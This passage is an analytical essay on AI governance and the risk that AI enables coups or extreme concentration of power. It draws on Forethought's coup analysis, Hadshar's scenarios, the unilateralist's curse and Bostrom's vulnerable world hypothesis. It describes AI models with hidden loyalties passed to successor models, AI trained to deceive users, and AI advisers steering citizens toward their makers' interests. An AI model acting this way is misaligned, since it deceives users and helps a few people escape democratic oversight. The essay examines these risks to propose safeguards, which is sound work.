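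France gathered another group on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut down their models, but there are no shared limits on how much risk a model may pose. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026, *International security of the AI*).

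### Restraining developers and directing AI

Nearly all of these measures restrain developers. Testing, auditors and shutdown mechanisms could reduce the risk that people lose control of AI, and a warning channel could keep an accident from becoming a war. But none of them, as reported, would give an international body the computing power to look for a vaccine or the money to pay for alignment research. A company could use all its chips for commercial work, such as writing advertisements, and still keep every promise it made in Paris and at the White House.

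Besides inspecting nuclear sites, the IAEA helps poorer countries use radiation to treat cancer and control insect pests. An AI agency modeled on it could similarly help health ministries use AI for early warning of outbreaks. Under the Finnish and Norwegian call, governments would give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which leaves some room for this kind of help. The only dangers mentioned in the call are those from AI itself.

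States could also direct some AI research without building AGI or banning anyone else from building it. A laboratory modelled more closely on CERN could buy computing power, get vetted access to companies' models and work on a short list of problems, such as vaccines for unknown viruses or ways to verify arms treaties. It would cost far less than Forethought's project, and its members would have no monopoly to fight over. It would depend on companies for the best models, so its members would have to legally require companies to provide access. It also wouldn't slow the race, so it could only supplement supervision.

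Britain may come closest to putting this kind of work on the agenda. It will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants AI at the forefront of the discussions. Libnanews reports that his government hopes to advance international standards and encourage using AI on major global challenges. The examples it gave in November were treatments for cancer and dementia.

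## The danger that those who direct AI seize power

Unlike a new treatment for dementia, some protective technologies would give their owners a great deal of power over other people. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro studied an early example, a defence against asteroids, and concluded that it was more dangerous than the asteroids.

### Sagan and Ostro on asteroids

Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless one onto it. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) thought that aiming an asteroid would be harder than deflecting one, but not vastly harder. They estimated that an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happens about once every 500,000 years, or about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century.

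A deflection system that stopped every such impact would still make the world more dangerous if the chance of someone misusing it to cause one was above 1 in 5,000 per century. Sagan and Ostro couldn't calculate that chance, but they thought it was probably much higher than the natural risk, since both Hitler and Stalin had ruled modern industrial states. They also doubted that sharing the technology among many countries, or giving it only to the United Nations, would prevent misuse.

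They did support a telescope survey to find the large asteroids, at an expected cost of $300 million. But they advised against building a deflection system until the survey found a real threat. Astronomers would probably have decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk, and later technology might be cheaper and safer.

Founders Pledge, which published *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, does not share their fear. An asteroid might take years to arrive, other countries might notice someone moving it, and a large one would harm the attacker's country too. A government that wants to kill millions of people already has quicker weapons. In 2022, without waiting for a threat, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Few people saw this as a step towards a weapon.

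Asteroids are therefore probably a minor case. But the same two questions apply to any protective technology, including AI. Does it add more risk than it removes, and can people safely wait to build it?

### Rulers and the people who can refuse them

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. At one point they held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases, as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). But an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

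Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think AI could remove this kind of check. Their argument, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), goes roughly as follows:

1. Every ruler, even a dictator, depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help.
2. AI systems that surpass the best human experts, and can control robots, could do these people's work.
3. The systems' makers could design them to obey one person.
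4. One person or a small group could then take over a country, even an established democracy, without persuading many others to join in.
5. The new rulers could go on to replace their own supporters with AI, and might stay in power indefinitely.

The people best placed to seize power using AI are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers, many of whom also direct what AI is used for. Better alignment would not protect anyone from them, because a would-be dictator needs an AI system that does exactly what he or she intends.

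A coup in one country, though not an existential catastrophe by itself, could become one if the country was so far ahead in AI that its new rulers could dominate the rest of the world, and if AI then helped them hold on to power permanently. That outcome would meet Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

### Three risk factors and the proposed safeguards

An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and generals who feared a stronger enemy might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should handle illegal orders. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that armed forces divide control of their AI so that no one person commands enough of it to take over. Some orders might need approval from several senior officials,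 and judges might be able to veto them.

Such rules are hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim the other is breaking the law, and the AI system would have to decide which to obey.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, doing its official job well while secretly working for someone else. The head of an AI company would be best placed to arrange this, particularly once AI develops new models, because no engineer would then have to know. Each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next, and an army or a government could eventually buy one of them. In 2025 developers could already train a model to deceive its users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

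Forethought proposes independent audits to guard against hidden loyalties, with access to a model's inner workings and training data. Several people should check all the code that goes into a model, and armed forces should use AI from more than one company to develop their systems. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that others can tell whether someone has altered it. But if a developer's AI is far better than the auditors' AI, it may be able to hide things that they can't find.

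Exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or government has adopted AI. A few people might have AI that is much better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking. This becomes more likely as rising costs reduce the number of developers, and as the remaining developers replace researchers with AI or restrict their staff's access to it.

To prevent such a seizure of power, Forethought wants developers to tell officials, outside experts and legislators from all the major parties what their internal models can do. It also wants developers to record who uses the models and for what, with security measures that apply even to the chief executive. It recommends giving many people access to the most capable AI strategic advisers, so that no group can easily outwit the rest.

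This last proposal conflicts with vetted access, which Project Glasswing used to keep a dangerous hacking ability from criminals. Forethought accepts that the public can't have every capability, but wants several independent groups to have each one. That seems the right compromise, though each extra group gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

Someone determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards, but Forethought gives three reasons they could still help. Some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, need both parties' consent to change. Many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity came up, so making one harder may be enough to deter them. And as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have reason to support limits that would protect them from a rival.

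I find the third reply convincing only while the outcome is uncertain. Once one company or government is clearly ahead, its leaders will know that the limits mostly apply to them. This is a strong reason to agree on the safeguards early.

### Losing power without a coup

Power could also become concentrated while every institution stays in place. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines an American company that automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the government merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives, and the company gets three of the council's nine seats. By 2032 AI companies provide most of the federal government's tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the attempt fails. By 2035 the executives' systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options,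 so the executives don't need to seize control openly, though they could.

AI could make it easier to seize power partly for economic reasons. Elected governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If machines did nearly all the work, that reason would mostly disappear. Citizens could still vote, but their strikes would do little economic damage.

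One company or country could also simply outgrow the others. No country has more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company has as much as 1%. Suppose a company starts with 1% and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. The company would produce half the world's output after about seven years and 99% after about fourteen. No large company has ever grown this fast for so long. It would need to keep its monopoly on the best AI, and its suppliers and its government would want a share of the proceeds.

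The other part of the route is what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together in their own interests. In her scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers whether the merger is a good idea, and the advisers, which mostly run on the merging companies' models, say yes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes people voting for whoever promises them the most, happy because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. In her interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of her view, who wins elections may become less important than whether elections still matter at all.

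It is hard to say where such a process would become wrong, since companies are allowed to grow, lobby and sell advice. A law against coups wouldn't apply to any step. But a slow process gives people more time to object, and it may stop short of a full seizure of power. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar discusses an argument that power grabs matter most because it would be difficult for one person to end up in charge without a power grab. Even if that is right, she isn't sure whether people should concentrate on preventing the final grab or the earlier erosion of checks and balances.

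Hadshar also describes forces that could reduce this danger. Competition could give ordinary customers access to very capable AI. Cheaper ways to build good models could increase the number of developers. AI could also make it easier to find out what citizens want and what officials are doing.

### Whether the premises hold

The argument about coups depends on AI that does not yet exist. In April 2025 Forethought wrote that AI was too limited to help much with a coup. AI's hacking ability has advanced quickly since then, and in September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities. But the agents that tried open-ended research that year showed poor judgement, and planning a takeover would require good judgement. Replacing soldiers would also require robots that can do almost anything a person can. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an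 hour to run and might eventually cost less than $1, but admits that they need major technical progress first. Exclusive access to advanced AI is therefore a more immediate danger than a robot army.

Rivals may also keep up. In June 2026 Anthropic expected other developers to match its restricted model within 6 to 12 months. At the current pace of progress, a six-month lead is unlikely to be enough to overpower a government. But if AI made research ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now, and a competitor who had started only slightly behind could be helpless. Governments might also end the competition by merging the developers, as in Hadshar's scenario. A single international project would end it by design, so it would need strong checks among its members.

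Law and staff still constrain leaders. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers avoided using force, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court later removed the president from office. The law worked partly because soldiers were reluctant to break it, which supports the argument's starting point.

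Staff don't always check the power of the person in charge. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They used their power to protect a chief executive from the board that was meant to supervise him, but he still needed their support to return. A chief executive whose researchers were all AI systems wouldn't need that support, and would have nobody who could resign in protest.

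Fear of a coup can become a reason to seize power first. Suppose a leader values a future in which nobody seizes power at 100, one in which she does at 60, and one in which a rival does at 0. If the rival has a probability *q* of seizing power, then waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *q*) to her. When *q* is above 40%, she does better by moving first, assuming she would succeed. Her rival can reason the same way, so the more either of them fears a coup, the more reason the other has to fear one.

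In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a government AI project gives his systems a hidden loyalty because he fears that military officials will misuse them. He probably thinks he is preventing a disaster. A similar fear led the physicist Joseph Rotblat to work on nuclear weapons. In 1939 he realised that a uranium bomb might be possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on one, and he helped start Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

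People who warn about coups should therefore also support safeguards that rivals can check. In the example above, an inspection that lowers *q* from 50% to 20% makes waiting the better choice, without changing what either leader wants. A warning without such a check could raise *q* and make things worse.

### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat was one of several scientists who could have revealed the idea of a bomb, and it would have taken only one of them to reveal it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse such situations in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that everyone involved wants to do good but may misjudge what would be good. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin released some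 because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If *N* people each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten people each have a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The same problem occurs in reverse when everyone has to agree. If ten governments must all approve a good treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block it about 40% of the time.

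Other rules give very different results with the same ten people:

| Who can decide | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the ten | 40% | less than 1 in a trillion |
| One person chosen in advance | 5% | 5% |
| A majority of at least six | about 3 in a million | about 6 in 100,000 |
| All ten together | less than 1 in a trillion | 40% |

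Majority voting looks extremely good here only because the mistakes are independent. If all ten people rely on the same AI adviser and always make the same mistake, every figure in the table becomes 5%. Using advisers from several companies would therefore help protect against honest errors as well as hidden loyalties.

The single decision-maker also does better than ten people who can each act alone. This seems to support giving one body control over dangerous AI projects, but the 5% error rate applies only to someone who means well. If one of the ten wants to misuse the project, a single decision-maker chosen at random from the group has a 10% chance of being that person. A majority vote would usually defeat that person.

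Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. People can share their evidence, take a vote, or follow existing laws and institutions. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed after scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in 1975. Someone who can't consult the others can still require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could each act, each should wait for an estimate of at least one standard deviation above zero, because whoever acts is likely to be the most mistaken.

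One objection to deferring to the group is that many people who acted alone were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support a general rule of deference, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action too strongly. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case against them on the point they concede.

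A better answer is to require different levels of agreement for different actions. An engineer who finds a hidden loyalty in a model should be able to report it without anyone's agreement. A mistaken report would waste some of investigators' time, but preventing people from reporting alone could allow a coup to succeed. Launching something that others can't undo should require much wider agreement. Forethought's recommendations to protect whistleblowers and share control over military AI are therefore consistent.

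### Bostrom's case for central control

As the number of people who can cause a disaster grows, the chance that one of them will do so approaches certainty. Bostrom develops this idea in a 2019 paper, where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys any civilisation that invents it.

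Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. They need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have removed those materials from the world, and deterrence wouldn't have worked on everyone. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

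Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and states can't be reliably made to cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that somebody will usually want to do harm. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

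If it is true, he argues, general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. The policing might include the tags with cameras and microphones mentioned earlier, with AI watching for signs of an attack. Waiting for the threat to appear, which Sagan and Ostro advised for asteroids, would not be safe. A blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon, leaving the authorities only days or hours to respond. The surveillance system would take years to build, so it would have to exist already.

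This is the strongest argument for accepting a dangerous concentration of power. Bostrom acknowledges the danger, and calls a surveillance system that governments build but don't fully use "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring permission from several independent groups before the system operates, and letting officials see only what they need. A careful system built in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if the alternative is a worse system built in a panic.

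The economist Robin Hanson criticizes the argument in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns against making policy from extreme cases. The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that disaster is close, but a single discovery could cause a sudden jump in the damage small groups can do, which no trend would predict.

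Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventors don't draw technologies at random. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, find the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. This would be much less intrusive than watching everyone. But experts can easily misjudge which technologies are coming, as Bostrom's 2002 list of risks shows. Such a map could also help people looking for a weapon.

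Ćirković also thinks that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel isn't evidence of how common such people are, but their number affects whether surveillance would help. If surveillance stopped half of all attacks but doubled the number attempted, as many would succeed as before. If it stopped 99%, attempts would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel the benefit.

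I think the most important objection is that a society could cause an existential catastrophe by protecting itself against a lesser global one. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade. Either would be horrific, but humanity could recover. It might never recover from a world government that could watch everyone and had fallen under a tyrant's control.

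Strong central control is reasonable only if the danger it removes is worse than the danger it creates. The same is true of a system for deflecting asteroids. Nobody can estimate either danger of central control well enough to justify watching everyone. Bostrom himself recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, closer tracking of biological materials and better air filters.

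### Which protective tools are dangerous

Protective tools differ greatly in how much they would help someone seize power. The ratings in this table are rough judgements:

| Tool | What a hostile owner could do with it | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Almost nothing | Very low |
| Sewage testing for a whole city | Conceal an outbreak or invent one | Low |
| Screening of DNA orders | Block other people's research | Moderate |
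| AI that finds software flaws | Break into opponents' computers | High if few people have it |
| Automated alignment research | Give new models a hidden loyalty | High if outsiders can't audit it |
| Treaty enforcement | Disarm opponents and spare allies | Very high |
| Surveillance of individuals | Find and stop any opposition | Very high |

A tool is more dangerous if it works on people who refuse to cooperate. Surveillance and treaty enforcement have to work on such people, because their purpose is to stop activities that some people want to continue. A system that could find every secret weapons laboratory could probably also find all of the opposition's secret meetings. An air filter has no such use. It protects the government's critics as well as its supporters, and its owner gains nothing by being the only person who has one.

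Careful design can make some of these tools safer. Checking whether states are keeping a treaty is less dangerous than having the power to punish them, especially if the inspector reports only whether it found a forbidden weapon. Monitoring a few hundred high-risk laboratories is less dangerous than monitoring eight billion people. If enforcement needs a way to shut down computer chips, no single government should hold the key, a condition that Buterin's plan meets.

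Who directs a tool should also depend on how dangerous it is. A foundation or a company can pay for clean air without asking anyone's permission, because a bad decision would mostly waste money. However good its intentions, it shouldn't be able to run a surveillance system without a law that allows it, courts that can stop it, and inspectors it can't dismiss. A government agency should face the same requirements, since heads of state are among the people most able to stage a coup.

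Safer tools can also weaken the case for the dangerous ones. Suppose each person infected with an engineered virus would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halved this number and masks cut the rest by 40%, each would infect only 0.9 others (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak would shrink. Governments would have much less reason to watch every amateur biologist. Clean air does nothing about nuclear weapons or an AI system with a hidden loyalty, so governments will still need some monitoring of weapons and AI developers, but they can focus it on the relatively few places where people make warheads or train frontier models.
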